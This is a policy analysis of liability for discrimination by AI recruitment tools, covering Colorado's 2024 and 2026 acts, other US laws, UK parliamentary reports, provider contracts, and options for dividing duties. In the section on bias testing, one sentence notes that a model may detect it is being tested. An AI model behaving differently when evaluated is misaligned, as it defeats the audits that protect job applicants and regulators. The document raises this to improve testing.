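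According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to be presumed careful a developer had to give each deployer a statement about the system and the information needed for an impact assessment, and publish a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination. It also had to tell the attorney general and every known deployer within 90 days if it discovered that the system had probably caused discrimination, or received a credible report of this from a deployer. In the example of the 600 employers, one employer's report about older applicants could have led the vendor to warn all its other customers.

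Deployers had a matching duty of care. They had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and review it every year. They also had to notify the people affected, let them correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, offer an appeal to a human. Only the attorney general could enforce these duties.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) set no separate duties for general-purpose models. It defined a developer as anyone doing business in the state who developed or substantially modified an AI system, which was broad enough to include a model provider. But the duty of care applied only to high-risk systems, and a language model makes no decisions about people until someone uses it for that purpose. A provider could have argued that the vendor's recruitment product was the high-risk system and the model only a component. The attorney general could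 have answered that when a vendor passes on the model's score unchanged, the model is a substantial factor in the rejection. No court had to choose between these readings.

### What developers can foresee and deployers can see

Many technology companies said the act would lead firms to avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The developers' best argument is that the provider of a general-purpose model cannot test every use for every protected group, or every text an employer might add.

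The act partly answered this objection by covering only foreseeable risks. But so many researchers have now tested language models on CVs that any provider can foresee bias in hiring. The limit might therefore have protected providers less than it seemed to. Providers could also reasonably complain that they would learn the extent of the duty only when the attorney general sued one of them.

The argument for a duty on developers is that deployers cannot test what they cannot see. The US Chamber of Commerce gave this argument some support in October 2026, when it objected to a draft rule under the replacement act that would require deployers to name the sources of the data their vendors use. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, called the requirement "operationally infeasible" for deployers with complex vendor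 relationships. An employer that cannot find out where a vendor's data came from is unlikely to discover why a model marks applicants down for career breaks.

The technology trade group CTA wants liability rules to place responsibility on whoever is best placed to manage the risk. That could be the employer or the provider, depending on the risk. The employer is best placed to manage the risk from its own cut-off score, and the provider is best placed to manage the risk from patterns in the model's weights.

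### xAI's lawsuit and the federal campaign

Legislators could agree on little except delaying the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April, xAI, the maker of Grok, sued to stop the act. It argued mainly that the act interfered with free speech, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. xAI was a model provider, not a recruitment vendor, although the act's application to general-purpose models was uncertain.

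The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. According to Jenner & Block, it argued that liability for disparate impact "compels discrimination", because developers would have to distort their models' answers to even out results between groups. The argument has some force against a rule that requires equal selection rates, since the groups applying for a job may differ in qualifications. It is much weaker against a rule based on matched CVs, because a developer that stops its model from scoring the same CV differently under a different name is removing unequal treatment.

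Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, but Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* instead reports that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer. The case was still pending when Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, warned that the case might delay the new act too.

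The lawsuit was part of a wider federal effort. A December 2025 executive order set up an AI Litigation Task Force, and the administration published a framework for federal AI legislation in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the order as a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially overriding state AI laws. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a further federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

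A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and Congress appears not to have passed such an act by early December. The administration's pressure worked politically instead. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the administration's efforts among the concerns that led Colorado to set up the bipartisan committee whose recommendations became the new act. The replacement passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, less than two weeks after its introduction.

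### What the replacement requires

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision in most of the same fields as the earlier act, but does not list legal services. It is mainly a law about information. The table compares how the two acts apply to a rejected job applicant.

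| | 2024 act | 2026 act | Effect on the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developer and deployer | No general duty | Lost |
| Looking for bias | Impact assessment and yearly review by the deployer | Not required | Lost |
| Warning other deployers | Within 90 days of discovery | Not required | Lost |
| Developer's documents | Enough for an impact assessment | Intended uses, known limitations, types of training data, instructions, updates | Weaker |
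| Notice that software is in use | Yes | Yes, and a public posting is enough | Similar |
| After a rejection | Correction of data; human appeal if technically feasible | Software's role explained within 30 days; correction of data; human review if commercially reasonable | Similar, depending on the final rules |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to correct the breach, until 2030 | Weaker |
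| Suing a developer | No new right | No new right, but the act confirms that developers can be liable under state discrimination law | Clearer |

Under the new act, developers no longer answer for risks they should have foreseen, and deployers no longer have to assess systems they cannot examine. As a result, the act does not require anyone to test for bias. Developers must disclose known limitations, so a developer that has never compared its scores by age has nothing to disclose about age bias.

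The applicant may still learn more than she knows now, because an employer that rejects her with the software's help must tell her how to obtain the product's name, version and developer. If she did this for all 41 rejections, she could see that the same three products kept appearing. She would probably not learn that the three shared a model, because the developer named would be the vendor.

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require employers to give specific reasons for a rejection, including any inference behind it and the personal data that inference came from. If the software had inferred low commitment from a six-year gap, the employer would have to tell her. According to Crenshaw, the October version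 would also entitle her to her score or rank on request. The Chamber opposes this, arguing that people could use scores to work out how a model operates.

The rules will also determine how much a recruiter can rely on software before the act applies. Under the October version, if a recruiter saw the software's output and made a matching decision, the decision counts as influenced by the software unless the employer shows otherwise, for example with evidence of an independent review. The Chamber objects that a careful recruiter may have reached the same conclusion independently. But the employer, unlike the applicant, holds the records of how its recruiters work, so it makes sense for the employer to produce the proof. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, told the October hearing that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility. In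 July, EPIC and two other groups had asked for compulsory risk assessments before deployment, which would have restored part of the 2024 act.

### General-purpose models under the new act

The new act is more explicit about suppliers further up the chain, but mostly excludes them. A company that makes a component designed, marketed or contracted for use in decision-making software is a developer, unless someone builds the component into such software without the company's "actual knowledge". A provider that sells access to anyone on standard terms and does not ask what its customers build will therefore usually have no duties under the act, which gives providers a reason not to ask. A provider that signs a contract with a recruitment vendor for use in such software is a developer and must supply the documents.

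The August draft would make "midstream developers" collect the documents of any covered component and pass them on. Its example is a company that builds an application on another company's language model. The company would have to obtain the model's documents "to the extent possible", but there may be no documents to obtain if the provider is not a developer under the act.

The act's definition of decision-making technology also excludes a chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its terms forbid that use. If a recruiter used such a chatbot to choose between applicants, the employer might claim that the act does not apply and that it owes them no notice. The applicants could reply that the exclusion fails because the recruiter intended that use. The result is clearer under the EU's AI Act, where the employer takes on the vendor's duties.

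### Dividing the blame in a discrimination claim

Under the new provision most important to applicants, a developer or deployer "may be held liable" in lawsuits under existing state law for discrimination in a decision that the software materially influenced. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin had to rely on the word "agent" as the basis for suing the vendor, whereas Colorado's legislature has named developers directly. A vendor could still argue that the act creates no new right to sue, and that an applicant must first find a duty in Colorado's discrimination law that applies to software companies.

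A court must divide fault between developers and deployers according to their share in the violation. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as the developer intended, marketed or agreed. Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant $50,000 and finds the employer 60% at fault and the vendor 40%. If she sued only the employer, she might recover $30,000, unless existing law makes each defendant liable for the whole sum. She therefore has good reason to sue both, and the act preserves her ability to do so. But dividing fault requires evidence of what caused the rejection, such as tests that change one component at a time. If the model provider does not count as a developer, the act assigns it no share of the fault, and the employer and vendor would presumably share the whole loss.

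The act also voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination. A vendor cannot require an employer to cover damages for the vendor's own conduct, the practice that worried Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The ban clearly covers contracts between developers and deployers. Its effect on a contract between a vendor and its model provider is less certain, because both may be developers, or the provider may be neither a developer nor a deployer.

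### Texas, Illinois, California and New York City

Texas and Illinois divide responsibility differently from Colorado, under laws in force since January 2026. Texas forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. This covers model providers, but they rarely intend to disadvantage anyone, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, whatever their intent, but the ban does not cover the companies that supply the AI.

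California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's new act. The regulations cover only software that substantially replaces human decisions, and generally let people opt out or appeal to a human (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer need not offer either for a tool that only assesses ability to do the job, if the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. Employers that want this exemption therefore have a reason to test their tools, which Colorado's new act does not give them.

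New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age. In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit results and 13 had posted the required notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

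Enforcement added little pressure. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that New York City's regulator had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Colorado's new act also relies on a single enforcer, and on employers to judge whether their software materially influenced a decision. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

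## Options for dividing duties between model providers, vendors and deployers

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked ministers to create a duty similar to the one Colorado had dropped four months earlier, which required developers to prevent discrimination. The committee concluded that the duty to prevent harm should rest with whoever is best able to prevent it. British law puts that duty mostly on the organisation that uses the software.

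### What the Joint Committee proposed

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI Bill that covers the whole supply chain. Everyone who designs, develops or deploys an AI system would have to carry out due diligence, meaning checks needed to prevent an unacceptable risk to human rights. The duty would be stricter for more serious risks and would depend on the company's role in the chain. High-risk systems would also need approval before anyone could supply or use them. A single independent regulator would take complaints, write codes of practice and punish breaches.

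The report contains 20 recommendations but no draft clauses (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). It suggests the EU's AI Act as a useful starting point for the due diligence duties. The Act has a gap on discrimination, because it requires the vendor to test for bias but does not generally require the model provider to do so. A British Bill that copied it would leave the shared model in the 600-employer example largely unexamined.

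### The government's position

Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister for AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that existing law already applied. The Committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that liability is the same whether an organisation uses AI or an older statistical method, and that developers are subject to the Equality Act. He is right, but this helps a rejected applicant very little, because only the Act's provisions on causing or knowingly helping discrimination could plausibly make a model provider liable to her. His department had been more specific in its written evidence, stating that organisations deploying AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs".

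Narayan accepted that most regulators check compliance only after a system is released. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which of them could block one beforehand, he cited the conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. He listed contract, negligence, data protection and employment law as routes to compensation, but said the government needed to watch closely whether they were adequate.

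He also described an exception, the government's decision to make model developers criminally liable in connection with models that can create child sexual abuse material. The government therefore does not object in principle to duties on model developers. It could reply that this material is illegal in any context, while scoring an applicant lower for a career break may be justified for some jobs. That difference is a reason to require providers to test and warn, rather than to ban unequal scores.

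The government's reply to the Committee was due on 14 November. Ten campaigners and academics complained in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that no reply had appeared, and the government seems not to have published one by early December. A new Prime Minister took office in July, and Narayan now attends Cabinet, so his February evidence may not reflect current policy.

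A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has since proposed a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. The duty is one of five approaches proposed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The report also lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including inadequate liability and redress and the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. It is mainly about the most capable models and risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Unless Parliament addressed discrimination when defining acceptable harm, a provider could meet the new duty without ever comparing how its model scores men and women.

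### What model providers' contracts say

Until Parliament acts, who pays will depend largely on contracts. The large providers' standard terms show that they expect customers to use their models for hiring. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment and housing, without human review. Google's policy of December 2024 had a similar rule. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 listed CV screening as a high-risk use that required review by a qualified professional and disclosure of AI use. But Anthropic said these requirements applied to consumer products, not dealings between businesses, so they may not cover products that vendors sell to employers.

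These clauses give a provider grounds to cut off a customer that rejects people automatically. They also help the provider in court, because it can argue that the customer broke them. They do not remove bias from the model, and a recruiter who reads only the model's summary may not notice it.

All three companies promised to cover business customers' losses from claims that a model or its output infringed intellectual property. These standard indemnities did not extend to discrimination claims. OpenAI's 2025 business terms instead required customers to indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from the applications they built, and capped most of OpenAI's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months.

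Suppose the first vendor pays £60,000 a year for access on such terms, and 100 applicants win £20,000 each, or £2 million in total, because of a bias in the model. Even if the vendor proved that the provider had broken the contract, it could recover at most £60,000, or 3% of the total. If the applicants had sued the provider as well, the vendor might have to cover the provider's losses too.

Large customers can get better terms. *AI and accountability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that developers and deployers negotiate heavily over compliance, and that their contracts often oblige the developer to help the deployer meet its regulatory duties. A small recruitment company is less likely to get such a clause because, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes, smaller firms may lack the bargaining power for custom terms.

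Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in a company's standard terms. The Act generally does not protect a business that has agreed to indemnify its supplier against other people's claims. It also does not normally apply if Californian law governs the contract, or if English law governs it only because the parties chose it.

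### The Taskforce's answer on contract and negligence

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, written by a panel of barristers and published in July 2026, concludes that contract will generally be the main way to divide liability within an AI supply chain and that AI poses no special difficulty for contract law. The Taskforce is an industry-led group chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, a leading judge. Its statement does not bind courts, but they have often cited its earlier statements on digital assets.

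People outside the chain, such as job applicants, usually have to rely on negligence, which requires a duty of care, careless conduct and foreseeable harm. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the Taskforce's view that developers of narrowly targeted applications and careless users are likely to be liable. The Taskforce considers developers of general-purpose models usually unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

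A provider would struggle to call bias in hiring unforeseeable when its own policy lists CV screening as a high-risk use. The woman with 41 rejections would still find it hard to win a negligence claim, because English courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses, such as wages from a job she did not get, unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards her. Her main claim is therefore under the Equality Act, which is not among the areas of law that Whittaker lists in the statement.

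The statement is more helpful on causation. Whittaker reports that the final version allows for courts to ask whether a party "materially contributed" to the damage, even if its act alone was not decisive. That test would suit the gaps Karvonen and Marks found, which appeared only when a model was given a particular employer's text. The Taskforce also expects developers' exposure to liability to grow as their systems become more autonomous, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. If an AI agent shortlists, interviews and rejects people by itself, its developer will find it harder to blame the employer.

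The Taskforce and the Joint Committee reached such different conclusions partly because the Taskforce asked whether English law has rules that can settle a dispute, while the Committee asked whether the law gives the companies that shape AI systems enough reason to prevent harm. A court can easily apply a contract even if it leaves the whole loss with the weakest party.

### Seven options on the running example

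The table applies seven ways of dividing duties to the three products and 600 employers.

| Option | Who pays | Evidence it opens up | Small firms | Publishers of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer liability alone | The employer | One employer's records | Small employers carry the risk | Unaffected |
| Vendor as agent | Vendor and employer | Records from all the vendor's customers | Small vendors carry more risk | Unaffected |
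| Joint liability with contribution | Any liable party, which then recovers shares from the others | Tests of each component, if the claim is large enough | Can recover from suppliers, but need a second case | Face claims for products they never see |
| Provider duty to test and disclose | The provider, for testing | Results for each version of the model | Vendors' own tests become cheaper | Must test before release |
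| Limits on contract terms | Each party, for its own share | None directly | Protected from terms they cannot negotiate | Little effect |
| Pooled outcome data | Vendors and the regulator | Gaps across employers and products | Small vendors must report | Vendors report which weights they use |
| Prior approval | The company seeking approval | Test results before sale | Fees and delay favour large vendors | Regulator checks the products built on them |

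### Deployer liability alone

Holding the employer liable is close to the present British position. It gives the applicant a defendant she can identify and the employer a reason to demand evidence from its vendor.

The weakness is that each of the 600 separate risks may be too small to make anyone act. Suppose each employer expects discrimination claims to cost it an average of £3,000 a year, and a thorough test of one product costs £40,000. No employer will buy the test on its own. Together, the first vendor's 300 customers expect claims to cost them £900,000 a year, so the test is well worth buying for the group. They could share it for £133 each, but any one of them would benefit just as much if the other 299 paid.

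A vendor could build the cost of testing into its price, and some do test their products. But an employer can't easily tell a good test from a bad one, so a vendor that tests thoroughly may lose customers to a cheaper rival.

### The vendor as an agent

Making vendors liable as agents would put the combined risk on the company that holds the records. Parliament could avoid the narrow approach in *Kemeh* by adopting California's definition of an agent, which does not mention control. An applicant could then use figures from hundreds of employers against the vendor.

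Vendors would object that they cannot justify a criterion for jobs they know little about. The Equality Act already deals with part of this problem, since an employer's successful justification also protects its agent. But an employer with no interest in the case may not bother to supply the proof, so a tribunal should be able to bring the employer into the case.

A harder problem is that a vendor with a turnover of £4 million could not survive 1,000 awards of £20,000, and insurers may refuse to cover such awards. An applicant gains little from a judgment against a bankrupt company, so the employer should remain liable as well. Agency also does not address the model that the three vendors share, so each would pay for a bias that it had not created and might be unable to remove.

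### Joint liability with contribution

Under joint liability, a claimant can collect the whole award from any liable defendant, who can then claim a fair share, called a contribution, from the others. English law already has both rules. In *London Borough of Hackney v Sivanandan* (2013), the Court of Appeal confirmed that people who cause the same indivisible harm through discrimination are each liable for all of it. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a court divide the loss as it finds just and equitable.

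The 1978 Act protects model providers because a defendant can claim a contribution only from someone who is also liable to the victim for the same damage. Suppose a tribunal awards an applicant £20,000, and the fair shares would be 20% for the employer, 30% for the vendor and 50% for the provider. If the provider is liable to her, the three pay £4,000, £6,000 and £10,000. If the provider owes her no duty, the employer and vendor split the whole sum in the same ratio, paying £8,000 and £12,000. They can therefore claim a contribution from the provider only if Parliament first gives it a duty towards the applicant.

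In *Brennan v Sunderland City Council* (2012), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that employment tribunals cannot decide contribution claims. An employer that loses in a tribunal would need to bring a second case in another court to seek a contribution, if it can claim one at all.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for US states in July that would create the missing duty. It would treat the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and allow joint liability along the value chain. A developer would not count as the manufacturer if someone else had substantially altered the model. The third vendor in the example fine-tunes the model, so it might lose its claim against the provider even if the bias was there before. A rule based on where the bias came from would be fairer. Jahangir (2026) reports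 in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that calls for new liability rules in Europe have revived since the Commission withdrew its proposed directive.

Providers object that claimants would always pursue the richest company, even when it was barely at fault. If the employer and vendor were insolvent, a provider responsible for 5% of the harm could have to pay the whole award. Legislators could address this by making a defendant liable for the whole award only if its share of the fault exceeded a threshold, such as 25%, and otherwise only for its own share.

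Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) warns that it may be much harder in AI supply chains to establish who controlled or influenced an output. Experts could find out by changing one component at a time, but their fees would be high and could exceed the sum in dispute over a single £20,000 award. Contribution would therefore matter mainly in group claims or in settlements between large companies.

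Publishers of open weights would face the greatest difficulty. They cannot see who uses the model and, because they charge nothing, cannot cover the risk through the price. A university laboratory might stop publishing weights as a result. Parliament could limit publishers' liability to faults they knew about, or should have found, at the time of release.

### A provider duty to test and disclose

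The Joint Committee's due diligence could consist of compulsory tests on foreseeable uses. A provider would run matched CVs, loan applications and tenancy applications through each new version of its model, compare the results by protected characteristic, publish them and warn vendors of any gaps.

Running the tests is cheap. The audit by Gao and colleagues took 48,048 requests per model. If each request uses 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost £3, one such audit costs

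48,048 × 2,000 × £3 / 1,000,000 ≈ £290.

A broader programme with ten tasks, five protected characteristics and texts from ten employers would be 500 times as large and cost about £144,000 per version. Designing the tests and investigating the gaps would cost more. A company with billions in revenue could afford this but a small laboratory could not, so the duty should increase with a provider's size or the number of people its model affects.

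A model may pass standard tests and still show bias with an employer's own text, or may detect that it is being tested. Keeping the test prompts secret and changing them regularly would make the tests harder to detect. The effect of employers' text is a reason to require vendors to test as well, with the provider's results as a baseline. If the model alone shows a 0.5-point gap and the vendor's product shows a 3-point gap, the vendor should look first at its own prompt and how that prompt interacts with the model.

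Compulsory testing also stops providers from gaining by staying uninformed. Section 112 of the Equality Act applies only to those who knowingly help someone breach the Act, so a provider that tests voluntarily may create evidence against itself.

The applicant would not be compensated for a breach of the duty unless Parliament also let people sue over it. Even without that right, published results could help her raise a presumption of discrimination against the employer, much as Pocornie did with research on face detection.

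A publisher of open-weight models has to test them before release because it cannot recall the copies. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended in 2023 that policymakers focus on how companies release AI systems when allocating responsibility. A publisher could meet the duty by attaching the test results to the download. Someone who later fine-tunes the model would have to test the altered version.

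### Limits on contract terms

Colorado's new law prevents developers and deployers from shifting the cost of their own discrimination onto each other. A British version could also ban contract clauses that stop customers from testing a model for bias or publishing the results.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The standard terms described above support part of this claim. Pinsent Masons notes that English courts intervene only in limited circumstances, even when one party has much more bargaining power, so they are unlikely to correct the imbalance.

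Providers would respond that they will raise prices or refuse to serve recruitment companies. Higher prices are not a strong objection, because the cost of discrimination would then fall on the products that cause it. Refusal is a more serious problem for small vendors, which might switch to open-weight models that nobody takes responsibility for. A ban on unfair terms would also achieve little without a statutory duty on the provider, such as a duty to test. If the provider owes the applicant no duty, it has no share of the loss to pass on to the vendor, and the vendor's contract claim still depends on what the provider promised.

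### Pooled outcome data for a regulator

The gap of 3 percentage points in the running example can't be detected from one employer's records but is clear in the combined records of eighteen. A regulator could require every recruitment vendor to report twice a year how many people in each group applied for each job and how many were shortlisted, along with the name and version of the model the vendor uses.

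Knowing the model's name lets the regulator compare products. Suppose three products that share a model all shortlist women 3 percentage points less often than men, while four products on other models show no gap for similar jobs. This would justify asking the provider for its tests, though it would not prove that the model was the cause. If all seven products showed the same gap, the model could still be the cause, because models from different companies often favour the same people.

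The EHRC could already gather similar figures through an inquiry, but regular reports from vendors would show a change after a model update without an employer or applicant having to suspect a problem first. Because vendors would file the reports, the duty would also cover products built on open-weight models without imposing anything on the models' publishers. If the regulator published the gaps for each product, a claimant could use them as her first evidence.

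Privacy is an obvious concern because the regulator would hold records of jobseekers' sex, age and ethnic origin. Collecting only totals would avoid most of the risk but would hide repeat applications. If vendors gave each applicant a code, and all generated it in the same way, the regulator could recognise repeat applicants without knowing their names. Coded records are still personal data, so Parliament would have to restrict their use and set a date for deleting them. Many applicants would decline to state their ethnic origin, so the figures would be most reliable for sex and age.

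The work would need staff. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have responsibilities for AI but none is dedicated to it. The Joint Committee's proposed regulator could collect the data once and share it with the EHRC, which has legal powers on discrimination but lacks the budget for analysts.

### Prior approval

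Chakrabarti suggested to Narayan that AI can do serious harm, as medicines can, but unlike them has no approval regime in Britain. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet. A recruitment product is easier to assess than the internet because it has one main purpose and a measurable result. Requiring approval would put the burden of proof on the vendor before any applicant had lost out on a job.

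Having the regulator review every product change would also be the slowest and most expensive option. If 150 recruitment products each changed four times a year, the regulator would have to carry out 600 reviews a year. At 15 working days each, they would take 9,000 days, or about 41 full-time reviewers. At £80,000 a year per reviewer, that would cost £3.3 million, almost a fifth of the EHRC's frozen budget, for recruitment alone. A small vendor might run out of money while waiting for a review.

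The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers get advance approval for a plan of future changes to AI medical devices, so changes within the plan don't need a new review. A similar arrangement could reduce the work of reviewing recruitment tools. The vendor would commit to rerunning a fixed test after every model update and to returning for review if the gap in results between groups exceeded a limit. An article on Wired-Gov, a public-sector news site, reports interest among procurement specialists in certifying products instead of whole organisations, which could also spare small employers from each repeating the same checks.

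Approving the model itself makes less sense as a way to prevent discrimination, because most of its uses do not exist yet when the provider releases it, though it might be needed for other dangers. *Guardrails for growth* notes that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond Britain's legal reach, and that open weights are hard to control after release. Approving the recruitment product avoids both difficulties, because the vendor has to sell it in Britain.

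Ball (2025), an American policy researcher, proposes a voluntary alternative for the most advanced models. Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. The scheme could attract companies that would resist compulsory approval, and small developers could stay out of it. But if misuse included a vendor's biased use of the model, certification could protect the developer from a claim by the woman with 41 rejections before any court had decided whether she could sue it. Certification that covers discrimination should therefore count as evidence that the developer took care, but the developer should remain liable if the bias came from its model.
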